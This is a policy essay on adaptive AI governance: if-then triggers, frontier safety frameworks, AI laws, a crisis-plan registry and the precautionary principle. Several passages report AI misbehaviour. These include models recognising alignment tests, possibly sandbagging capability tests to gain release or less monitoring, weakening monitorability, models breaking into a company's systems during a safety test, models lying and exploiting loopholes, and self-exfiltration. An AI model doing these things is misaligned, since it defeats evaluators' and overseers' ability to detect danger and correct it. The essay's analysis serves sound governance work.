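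On the Thames, the Environment Agency will raise the upstream walls by about half a metre before barrier closures reach 50 a year, so that it can let higher tides through and close the barrier less often. For the 6.5-metre limit, its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options, from improving the existing barrier to building a new one with locks further downstream. Four have very similar balances of costs and benefits, so the agency has good reason not to choose yet.

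A flood agency cannot wait until the water reaches the limit to start on a new barrier, because a barrier takes so long to build. A measure's *lead time* is the time between starting on it and having it work. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, call the last moment at which planners can start the next measure and still have it ready a *decision node*. The agency expects its current barrier to fall below the required standard in 2070 and allows 30 years for design, approval and construction, so it must choose the next measure by 2040. Until then, it must keep the rights to the land for every option.

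The agency checks whether 2070 is still the right date by watching *signposts*, which are indicators such as the rate of sea level rise and the condition of the walls. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, it reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten. A *trigger* is the signpost reading at which a prepared action starts.

According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full review moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050 and the deadline for choosing a barrier from 2050 to 2040. It also increased the time allowed for planning the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15. The review corrected these errors in time, but they show that experienced engineers can underestimate a lead time by half or more.

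The plan has not yet reached its largest decision, so its record cannot prove that the method works. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that nothing done in the short term could prove this, and that even after monitoring one plan for a long time, researchers would need a competing plan to compare it with.

### What carries over to AI and what does not

A government could build an AI policy from the same parts. The table gives one possible version.

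| Part of the plan | Thames | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard to meet | A set level of flood protection | No public release of a system that could help amateurs make biological weapons |
| Measure in place | Walls and the present barrier | Developers test their own systems before release |
| Tipping point | 50 closures a year; 6.5 metres at the barrier | Tests no longer reveal dangerous abilities |
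| Next measures | Higher walls, then one of seven options | Outside evaluators, licences, limits on computing power, a halt |
| Signposts | Sea level, condition of the walls | Test results, incidents, speed of AI research |
| Lead time | 30 years for a barrier | The time needed to pass a law and hire and train staff |
| Early preparation | Securing land for every option | Drafting laws, training evaluators, agreeing on inspections with other states |

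The tipping point is the weakest row. Engineers can calculate when water will go over a wall of known height, but nobody can calculate the score on a biology test at which an AI system becomes useful to a terrorist, so any threshold a government sets is partly a guess. The next measures are also less certain. People have built tidal barriers before, but nobody has enforced an international halt to AI development or contained a system more capable than its guards. Unlike the sea, developers and rival states may react to the plan.

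A trigger must also allow for how much AI will improve while the government prepares its response. Suppose a government thinks its present rules will be adequate until AI can complete tasks that take an expert 64 hours. The best systems now manage four-hour tasks, and this length doubles every six months, so they will reach the limit in two years. If a licensing body takes one year to set up, the trigger must be 16 hours, two doublings before the limit.

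If progress accelerates and the length doubles every three months, it doubles four times in a year. The trigger falls to four hours, so the government must start today. If the government had prepared well enough to set up the body in three months, the trigger would be 32 hours even at the faster rate. A shorter lead time therefore lets a government wait for better evidence before it acts.

Haasnoot and colleagues (2018) distinguish *performance* signposts, which measure whether a policy is meeting its aims, from *environment* signposts, which measure the outside forces that threaten it. In flood policy, damage is a performance signpost and sea level is an environment signpost. Damage is more likely to convince politicians, but sea level gives an earlier warning. Similarly, a cyberattack carried out by an AI system would persuade almost anyone, while test scores come earlier but are easier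 to dispute. Haasnoot and colleagues judge a signpost by whether it is measurable, gives timely and reliable warning, convinces those who must act, and is connected to an institution with the power to act.

A government can use both kinds for different decisions. In the example above, a score of eight hours might prompt officials to draft the licensing law, which costs little if the alarm is false. They could wait for a score of 16 hours, or for a serious incident, before hiring hundreds of inspectors.

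### If-then commitments and the laws of 2026

In AI policy, a trigger with a prepared response is usually called an *if-then commitment*. If a system shows a certain ability, then its developer or the government takes a certain step. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends these commitments for public bodies that use AI. Misuse or new abilities would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Officials would revise the arrangements every three or six months; the Thames plan's five-year reviews would be far too slow for AI.

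Developers already have such commitments in their *frontier safety frameworks*, company policies for the risks of their most capable models. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares three of them. Anthropic assigns its models AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has thresholds called High and Critical, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. When tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place, and named people decide whether it has met that requirement.

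Anthropic's framework changed most in 2026. The version published in February no longer requires the company to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company also promised a roadmap of safety goals and outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal early by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a policy on how fast AI development should go.

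*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The legislation would also limit the speed of development to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

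*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes two laws now in force, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, as chiefly requiring developers to publish their policies for catastrophic risks. SB 53 also protects employees who report such risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage them. Both laws make companies' if-then commitments public but leave companies to write them.

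The European Union's AI Act goes further by giving an institution the power to act on a warning. Its code of practice asks developers for a safety framework and a detailed report on how each model complies with it, and developers must send some of these documents to a regulator, the European AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But no test result obliges the Commission to restrict a model, so the response still depends on a decision made at the time.

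The history of the EU AI Act shows why some people want rules that adjust themselves. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, point out that the original categories had no place for general-purpose models, and that legislators could add one only because they were still negotiating. They also criticise the use of computing power to identify the riskiest models, since developers can train just below the threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They concede that adaptive rules have problems too, including uncertainty for companies and the risk of industry capturing the process.

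### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock think governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but prepare intensively to regulate it well, a strategy they call *radical optionality*. They assume that transformative AI may well arrive within ten years, and that its abilities, risks and benefits, and the best way to govern it, are profoundly uncertain. They also assume that it will inevitably need some government oversight because of its military importance, and that governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists to start.

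Most of their proposals would give officials better information. Developers would publish what they safely can and report sensitive details to a national agency, and independent auditors would later check that they follow their own policies. Employees could report serious dangers to the government even if no law had been broken. The reporting burden can be small. Under a rule that the US government proposed during Joe Biden's presidency and later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send roughly one email every few months.

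Other proposals would have governments pay enough to recruit AI experts, keep a reserve of specialists to call on in an emergency, fund their own testing institutes and set security standards to stop other countries from stealing models. Winter and Bullock also oppose blocking state AI laws before a federal law replaces them. A proposal in Congress would have done so for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

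Winter and Bullock use a Californian bill to show how quickly a fixed rule can go out of date. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The bill would not have covered that model, and changing the threshold would have required another bill. Earlier drafts let a regulator update the definition, but legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure small companies that the law would not affect them. Winter and Bullock prefer definitions that an agency can revise, with elected politicians supervising the agency.

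The strategy is radical in its budget. It calls for almost unlimited public spending on preparation, on the grounds that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is still worthwhile if it has a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history. This expected-value argument uses invented odds and would justify a great many projects. The case for preparation does not need it, since testing institutes and trained staff cost little next to the damage they might prevent. Preparation also shortens the lead time, which, as the earlier calculation shows, allows decisions to rest on better evidence.

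Critics may object that officials with the power to regulate will look for reasons to use it, or that a government could use its control of AI against its own citizens. Winter and Bullock take both dangers seriously. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers and argue that skill at testing models gives a government little extra ability to oppress people.

But leaving out those powers creates a gap, because Winter and Bullock's plan gives officials signposts and experts but few prepared responses. If the testing institute discovered a dangerous ability and the government had no legal authority to stop the release, Congress would have to act within weeks. Winter and Bullock note that Congress rarely legislates and that only 27 bills became law in 2023. They mention if-then rules as one way to make regulation flexible. A narrow law of this kind, taking effect only when a court or an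 independent panel confirms that a set threshold has been crossed, would fill much of the gap without granting open-ended power.

### A registry of planned responses

Mengesha is concerned with what happens after a trigger fires. Each developer's framework applies only to its own models and to one kind of danger at a time. None covers what a cloud provider, a hospital network and three governments should do if a model copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself, so they would first discuss their response during the crisis.

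Under Mengesha's proposed *Scenario Response Registry*, a public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerns them, naming the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, identify gaps and conflicts, and test the plans in exercises. The scenarios could be shared widely, but only those involved would have access to the plans.

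Suppose three developers each plan to move their models to the same cloud provider if intruders break into their systems. The provider plans to refuse new customers during a major attack. Each plan makes sense alone, but in a major attack the three developers would have nowhere to move their models. If all four companies file their plans in advance, the registry can find this conflict in an afternoon by comparing them.

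Other fields have comparable arrangements. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear agencies classify accidents on a common scale, so officials do not have to agree on terms during an emergency. But those systems developed over decades of experience with real accidents, and Mengesha thinks there may not be that much time with AI.

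Companies have little reason to join on their own. They would pay for preparation that benefits everyone, and a vague policy leaves them more room to bargain with regulators. Mengesha therefore proposes rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their declared trigger was met.

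The bond gives companies a reason to choose triggers that will never fire, because they lose money whenever they ignore one. The panel would therefore have to judge the thresholds as well as the responses. Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could also fail if companies file plans they cannot carry out, officials mistake having plans on file for being prepared, or interest groups influence the choice of scenarios. A first version could begin in one country and would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

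### How often a trigger can fail

The payoff table from the earlier sections can show how reliable a trigger has to be. Under a fourth option, Watch, the government permits AI development, spends 3 points on monitoring and preparation, and halts the work if a trigger shows that AI is becoming dangerous. Watch yields 7 if AI stays ordinary and 97 if it is controllable, 3 less than Permit in each case. If AI turns dangerous and the government halts the work in time, Watch yields −3.

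Let *q* be the share of dangerous futures in which the switch fails or comes too late. In those cases the government suffers the full loss of 80 as well as the cost of watching, so Watch's average payoff in the dangerous future is −3 − 80*q*. Restrict yields −20 there, so Watch is worse than Restrict once *q* exceeds about 0.21. The table also gives the equally weighted average over the three futures and the largest regret.

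| Option | Payoff if dangerous | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, *q* = 0 | −3 | 33.7 | 3 |
| Watch, *q* = 0.21 | −20 | 28.0 | 20 |
| Watch, *q* = 0.5 | −43 | 20.3 | 43 |
| Watch, *q* = 0.75 | −63 | 13.7 | 63 |
| Watch, *q* = 1 | −83 | 7.0 | 83 |
| Permit | −80 | 10.0 | 80 |
| Restrict | −20 | 7.3 | 62 |
| Halt | 0 | 0.0 | 100 |

How much failure a government can tolerate depends on its decision rule. If it maximizes average payoff, Watch is the best option until *q* reaches about 0.89, because a safeguard that imposes little burden is worth having even if it works only one time in five. If it minimizes maximum regret, Watch is best until *q* reaches about 0.74. A minister who mainly wants to limit the damage, and who cannot halt the work because a rival would continue it, should prefer Restrict once *q* reaches 0.21.

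These figures assign a probability to a failed switch. If nobody can estimate *q*, the government may have to count the failed switch as a separate future, in which Watch yields −83. Watch's largest regret is then 83, and minimax regret selects Restrict. Maximin ranks Watch below even Permit. Decision rules that don't use probabilities therefore give little weight to a safeguard that might fail, even if it rarely would.

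Larger stakes also leave less room for failure. If both losses in the dangerous future were 100 times as large, Watch would have a higher average than Halt only while *q* stayed below about 1.3%. A trigger that is reliable enough for fraud or ordinary cybercrime may be far too unreliable for loss of control over AI.

A trigger can also fail at any of four steps. Somebody has to measure the danger in time, the people in charge have to believe the measurement and act on it, the response has to take effect quickly enough, and rivals must not undermine it. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the trigger fails in 19% of cases, just under the 21% limit. If each works 90% of the time, it fails in 34%.

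### Evidence on whether triggers work

Nobody has measured *q* for AI, but there is evidence about each step in the chain. The measurement is getting harder because some models can tell a test from real use, as the previous section described. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. If a model behaves well when it suspects it is being observed, that is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

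A model that suspects it is being tested can defeat a trigger based on ability only if it also hides what it can do. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes how this could happen. A model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities because a person told it to, or because it wanted to be released or to face less monitoring. Anthropic also accepts that its measures of test recognition are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

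Monitoring after release could catch what the tests miss, but it is weakening too. Supervisors often use one AI system to check another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) and warned that such oversight was likely to become harder. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make systems easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

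A government can treat the loss of a reliable signpost as a trigger. Suppose that half of all dangerous systems escape detection, and that halting whenever the tests become unreliable would reduce this to a fifth but also cause a needless halt in a fifth of harmless futures. Watch's payoff in the dangerous future rises from −43 to −19, slightly better than Restrict's, and its average rises from 20.3 to 21.0 despite the false alarms. But the advantage is small, and the table omits some of the harm false alarms do. Mengesha points out that they erode trust in the system and create pressure to relax it.

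Some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models before release, even as the models became harder to assess (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). In July, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. A trigger that applies only at release would have come too late, so some triggers have to apply while a model is still in development.

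Even a clear signal may not lead to action. Anthropic had committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

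In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that announcing the change was better than silently breaking the promise, but argues that the change will make it harder for companies and governments to coordinate because others had relied on the promise. The earlier policy still had lasting effects, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed their own frameworks and California and New York included the idea in their laws. Mowshowitz also reports that Holden Karnofsky supported the change and thinks such specific commitments were a mistake from the start.

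The Environment Agency also revised its plan when circumstances changed, but it brought its main deadlines forward. The agency has no competitors and gains nothing from a weaker flood wall. Anthropic's pause on releases in November shows that a company can hold back voluntarily under competition, but not that a commitment written years earlier will bind a company when keeping it is expensive. Governments that want that assurance will have to put the trigger in law.

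One country's laws don't bind another, so competing states would have to agree on a trigger. Laboratory experiments suggest when they might succeed. In these experiments, players contribute to a common fund, and all lose heavily if the total falls short of a threshold. Mengesha cites 2014 experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold lay.

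For example, suppose ten developers each decide how much to spend on safety, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 15 points. If they all know that preventing it takes 100 points in total, each can pay 10. A developer that pays less saves at most 10 and loses 15, so they all pay. Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. A developer that withholds one point raises the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which costs it only 0.15 but costs the group 1.5. Every developer therefore keeps withholding points until nobody pays anything and the catastrophe is certain.

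Unlike players in a laboratory, developers and states can sign contracts, inspect each other and punish cheating, which makes cooperation easier. But experts disagree far more about where AI becomes dangerous than the developers in this example do about the total they need. A treaty can name an exact trigger, such as a 16-hour task, and inspectors can check whether a state has crossed it. A state that believes the danger begins much later would still gain by crossing it. Research that narrows the disagreement about where the danger begins would therefore make such a treaty easier to keep.

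## The precautionary principle

Many people who want to halt work on superintelligence think that evidence of danger could come too late to trigger a prepared response, so governments should act without waiting for it. They often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proven it. One motive for these rules, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is that people have often ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage.

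### Four versions applied to one release

Suppose a developer wants to release a model more capable than any before it. The developer's tests found no sign that the model can help amateurs make a biological weapon, but outside biologists think the tests could have missed this ability. The model would also speed up medical research. A regulator would reach different decisions about the release depending on which version of the precautionary principle it applied.

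Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under this version of the principle, an AI developer cannot defeat a restriction by pointing out that nobody has proven the danger, but the regulator may still decide against restricting the model. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' duties in international law, notes that even this weak reading can help shield a state that regulates from claims under economic treaties.

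A second version of the principle requires the developer to prove that the model is safe, and the regulator blocks the release until then. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* supports this for AI because developers should understand the threat from their products before selling them. It cites Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who argued in his dissent in a case about French nuclear tests that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. Much depends on the standard of proof. Tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, so a developer that had to prove safety with certainty could never release anything.

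*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version under which society should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to catastrophe. The regulator must therefore act if the biologists can describe a plausible route from the model to an epidemic, however unlikely that route is and however many patients the model would help. Otherwise, the release goes ahead and the developer doesn't have to prove anything.

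The European Union's version puts precaution in proportion to harm and cost. The philosophers Carter and Peterson find one EU description of the principle, as "enabling rapid response in the face of a possible danger", unhelpfully vague. More specific guidance, issued by the European Commission in 2000, asks for measures that are proportionate, that consider the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and that officials review as the science develops. The philosopher Daniel Steel defends a similar view with two tests. First, the principle must not forbid the precaution itself, as it would if the precaution created an equally plausible catastrophe. Second, the government should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

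Suppose an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and the regulator's advisers put the probability that the model causes one between 0.01% and 1%. Screening users who ask about biology would cost $50 million and remove 90% of the risk. This would prevent expected losses of $90 million to $9 billion, so screening is worthwhile across the whole range of estimates. Blocking the release would remove the remaining risk, preventing a further $10 million to $1 billion in expected losses, but would give up $2 billion in benefits. The proportionate response is therefore to release the model with screening. If the epidemic would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, blocking would prevent a further $1 billion to $100 billion in expected losses, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on where in the advisers' range the true probability lay.

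### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's core principle

The most careful argument for guarding against the worst outcome starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who defended maximin only for special circumstances. As Sunstein explains, Rawls set three conditions: the person choosing cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares very little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and faces other options with outcomes that "one can hardly accept". Rawls considered maximin a rule of thumb that works best when all three conditions hold to the highest degree.

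Rawls used the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst case, to design principles of justice. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions for using the rule to regulation and called the result a core precautionary principle. In Gardiner's example, you choose between option A, under which you receive $100 or are shot, and option B, under which you receive $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds has good reason to choose B, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. If that person knew that A paid $100 in all but one case in ten million, and that B almost always brought the slap, A might be better.

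Gardiner added that the bad outcome must be realistic, so that regulators do not have to guard against every disaster someone can imagine. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions.

Sunstein objects that the argument risks being trivial. People should obviously take a precaution that costs almost nothing, such as paying $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe of unknown probability. Real disputes concern expensive precautions, for which the condition about small gains fails. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts that any single principle captures people's intuitions, and argues that a collection of practices from navigation captures them better. A captain may slow down in fog, post a lookout and keep clear of rocks, and it makes little sense to ask which of these is the strongest form of precaution.

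### Does advanced AI meet the conditions?

Advanced AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' upper estimate of extinction risk was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower one. The economist Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they gave every event a probability. Sunstein replies that his dogs' choices also reveal such probabilities, and that the dogs may still face real uncertainty. But he thinks regulators usually know something about the odds. If they could put the risk between 1% and 5%, Gardiner's argument would not apply as it stands.

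Many supporters of a halt argue from estimates of the risk, not from ignorance of it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and call this unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Someone who trusts such figures does not need a special rule for unknown odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two grounds for focusing on the worst case: pessimism where sharp probabilities are missing, and giving bad outcomes extra weight even where the probabilities are known. Only the second would still support a halt if forecasters came to agree on the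 probabilities.

AI appears to fail the condition about small gains. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and a person with an incurable illness may care about little else. Supporters of a halt can reduce the loss by keeping the AI that already exists. Scher and colleagues would also allow specialised systems, such as self-driving cars. Society would then give up only the added benefits of more general systems, but many people expect those to be the greatest.

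Gardiner's treatment of climate change suggests another reply. He considers the condition met there because the costs of stabilising emissions, though large, are said to be manageable, especially compared with the possible damage. By the same reasoning, the 100 points that controllable AI yields in the earlier payoff table would look small if the dangerous future meant a loss of 8,000 points instead of 80. But any sufficiently terrible outcome would then make every gain look small, so the condition would add no separate test and could not stop a government from giving up a great deal to avoid a remote disaster.

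Almost everyone agrees that human extinction is unacceptable, so the dispute is about whether advanced AI poses a credible risk of it. Scher and colleagues describe how it could. Developers shape an AI system's behaviour through automated training, which adjusts up to trillions of numbers, rather than writing it line by line. Nobody can read the system's goals from these numbers or set the goals directly, so a sufficiently capable system might pursue goals incompatible with human survival. As evidence, they cite models that lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. This makes the mechanism plausible, but disempowering humanity is far more extreme than cheating on a task, and no experiment has tested whether one would lead to the other.

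Informed people disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is realistic. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 20% chance of catastrophe, while US President Donald Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves judging its probability, so a regulator who applies Gardiner's test is not wholly ignorant of the odds.

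Some doubtful cases have also passed the test. The philosopher Jon Elster applied similar reasoning to nuclear power in 1983, and Sunstein thinks this example and Gardiner's example of genetically modified crops now look badly out of date. A precaution can be sensible even if the harm never comes, but these cases show how easily a new technology can appear to threaten catastrophe.

### High costs, lost miracles and new dangers

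Sunstein's own objections to maximin are that precautions can be very expensive and can do harm. Eliminating the worst case in every possible pandemic might require people to stay at home "today, tomorrow and the day after". Strict rules on modified crops might deny cheap nutrition to some of the world's poorest people.

Precautions can also prevent extremely good outcomes, which Sunstein calls miracles. When two options have about equally bad worst cases and one has an immeasurably better best case, he thinks regulators should choose that one. This reasoning applies to AI if halting development also has a terrible worst case.

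Precautions create dangers of their own, possibly catastrophic ones. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule, gives up America's technological lead and could leak sensitive information through inspections. More generally, the philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that because one can always imagine a precaution leading to catastrophe, a rule against every possible catastrophe forbids both acting and not acting. If a rival might release the dangerous system anyway, Halt's worst payoff in the earlier table is −80, the same as Permit's, so maximin no longer favors Halt.

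Scher and colleagues answer that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might control superintelligence. That may be right, but it relies on comparing how likely two bad outcomes are, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. Steel's test has the same difficulty, because a government needs at least a rough ranking of probabilities to say that a halt creates no danger as credible as the one it prevents.

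To judge whether governments should take strong precautions, Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes and what must be given up to avoid it. Suppose one option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin selects the first, which makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but little sense if people would barely notice it. Where the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn would be imprudent, he considers strong protection reasonable and names AI as a possible case. He accepts that society may then take too many precautions.

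### Permissionless innovation

The opposite default is *permissionless innovation*, a phrase that the American policy analyst Adam Thierer has championed. On this view, people should be free to try new technologies unless critics make a compelling case that these would cause serious harm, and society should deal with other problems as they appear. Supporters point to the internet. In the 1990s the US government mostly let companies launch online services without asking for approval, and nobody could have described most of the later uses to a regulator in advance. Licensing also makes some mistakes hard to see, because the victims of a harmful product complain, but the people who would have benefited from a blocked one never find out.

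Trump went further at the United Nations in September 2026, saying of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Thierer, by contrast, still allows restrictions once someone has made the case for them.

Dealing with problems as they appear works only if people survive them and can still correct them. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when training will produce a dangerous ability, so governments have to stop it before that point. Once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

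On this view, extinction also differs in kind from a forgone benefit. If a halt to AI development delays a cure by 20 years, many patients die who would have lived, but later generations still get the cure. Extinction would leave no one to benefit. The patients' loss is just as final for them, so the difference lies in how much of humanity's future each mistake destroys.

Treating extinction as different in kind from other harms leads to strange results if taken literally. One precise version of the precautionary principle requires the government, when two options could lead to equally terrible outcomes, to choose the one less likely to do so. To cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.999999%, it would then have to give up every medicine that AI could produce. Martin Peterson argued that a principle of this kind conflicts with other basic conditions on rational choice, and Stewart (2025),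 in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, finds that such conflicts extend to deep uncertainty. The sensible conclusion is to give extinction an enormous but finite weight. Rough probabilities then matter, and a halt has to reduce the risk by enough to justify the losses it causes.

Scher and colleagues also say that society demands strict safeguards, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than those from AI and would kill millions of times fewer people. This comparison is a good reason to be strict with AI developers but a weaker reason to ban their work, because nuclear regulators license power stations that operators can show are safe enough.

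### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most where the evidence is unclear. Suppose regulators cannot tell whether each of 30 new models is safe, and two of them are in fact dangerous. If developers have to prove safety, all 30 stay off the market, 28 of them needlessly. If the government has to prove danger, all 30 go on sale, including the two dangerous ones. In this case, developers should bear the burden if one dangerous release does more than 14 times as much harm as one needless ban.

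Federal policy in the United States puts little burden on developers. Under a June 2026 executive order, sharing models with the government before release is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The table shows how some proposals would change that.

| Proposal | Who has to show what | While the question is open |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Its supporters: scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Nobody builds it |
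| Treaty by Scher and colleagues, largest training runs | Those who want to lift the ban: the danger has passed | No training |
| The same treaty, medium-sized runs | The developer: the run deserves approval | No training |
| Sanders and Casar, superintelligence | No proof is enough, because the ban is permanent | Nobody builds it |
| Sanders and Casar, other advanced AI | The developer: the system deserves federal approval | No deployment |
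| FRONTIER Act | The government: adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | The government can suspend the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government: a judge must agree that such a risk exists | The model stays in use |

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably and strong public support. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The statement now has more than 71,000 signatures. It does not specify who would judge whether scientific consensus exists.

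The treaty turns a similar demand into rules. It forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about four times the higher limit, so the ban covers a scale that companies have already reached. States might lift it once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, which could take decades.

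A limit on computing also tends to lead to further restrictions. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability about threefold each year, so after five years a training run at the limit could match one that once needed about 243 times as much. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, reluctantly, because they see no other way to make the limit last.

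Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The Statement on Superintelligence concerns systems that significantly outperform everyone at essentially everything, so the bill's ban would begin much earlier. Even with evidence of safety, the ban would remain until Congress repealed the law. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new department had written rules, and then require approval before deployment, much as governments license medicines. It was unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

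The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, is closer to the proportionate version of the precautionary principle. Independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. That assessment depends on probabilities that experts dispute. The bill does not require approval before each release, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

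Under the emergency procedure, a provisional order can take effect on a preliminary judgment and last up to 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has the burden of proving that adequate evidence supports the order, but the model can remain suspended in the meantime. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

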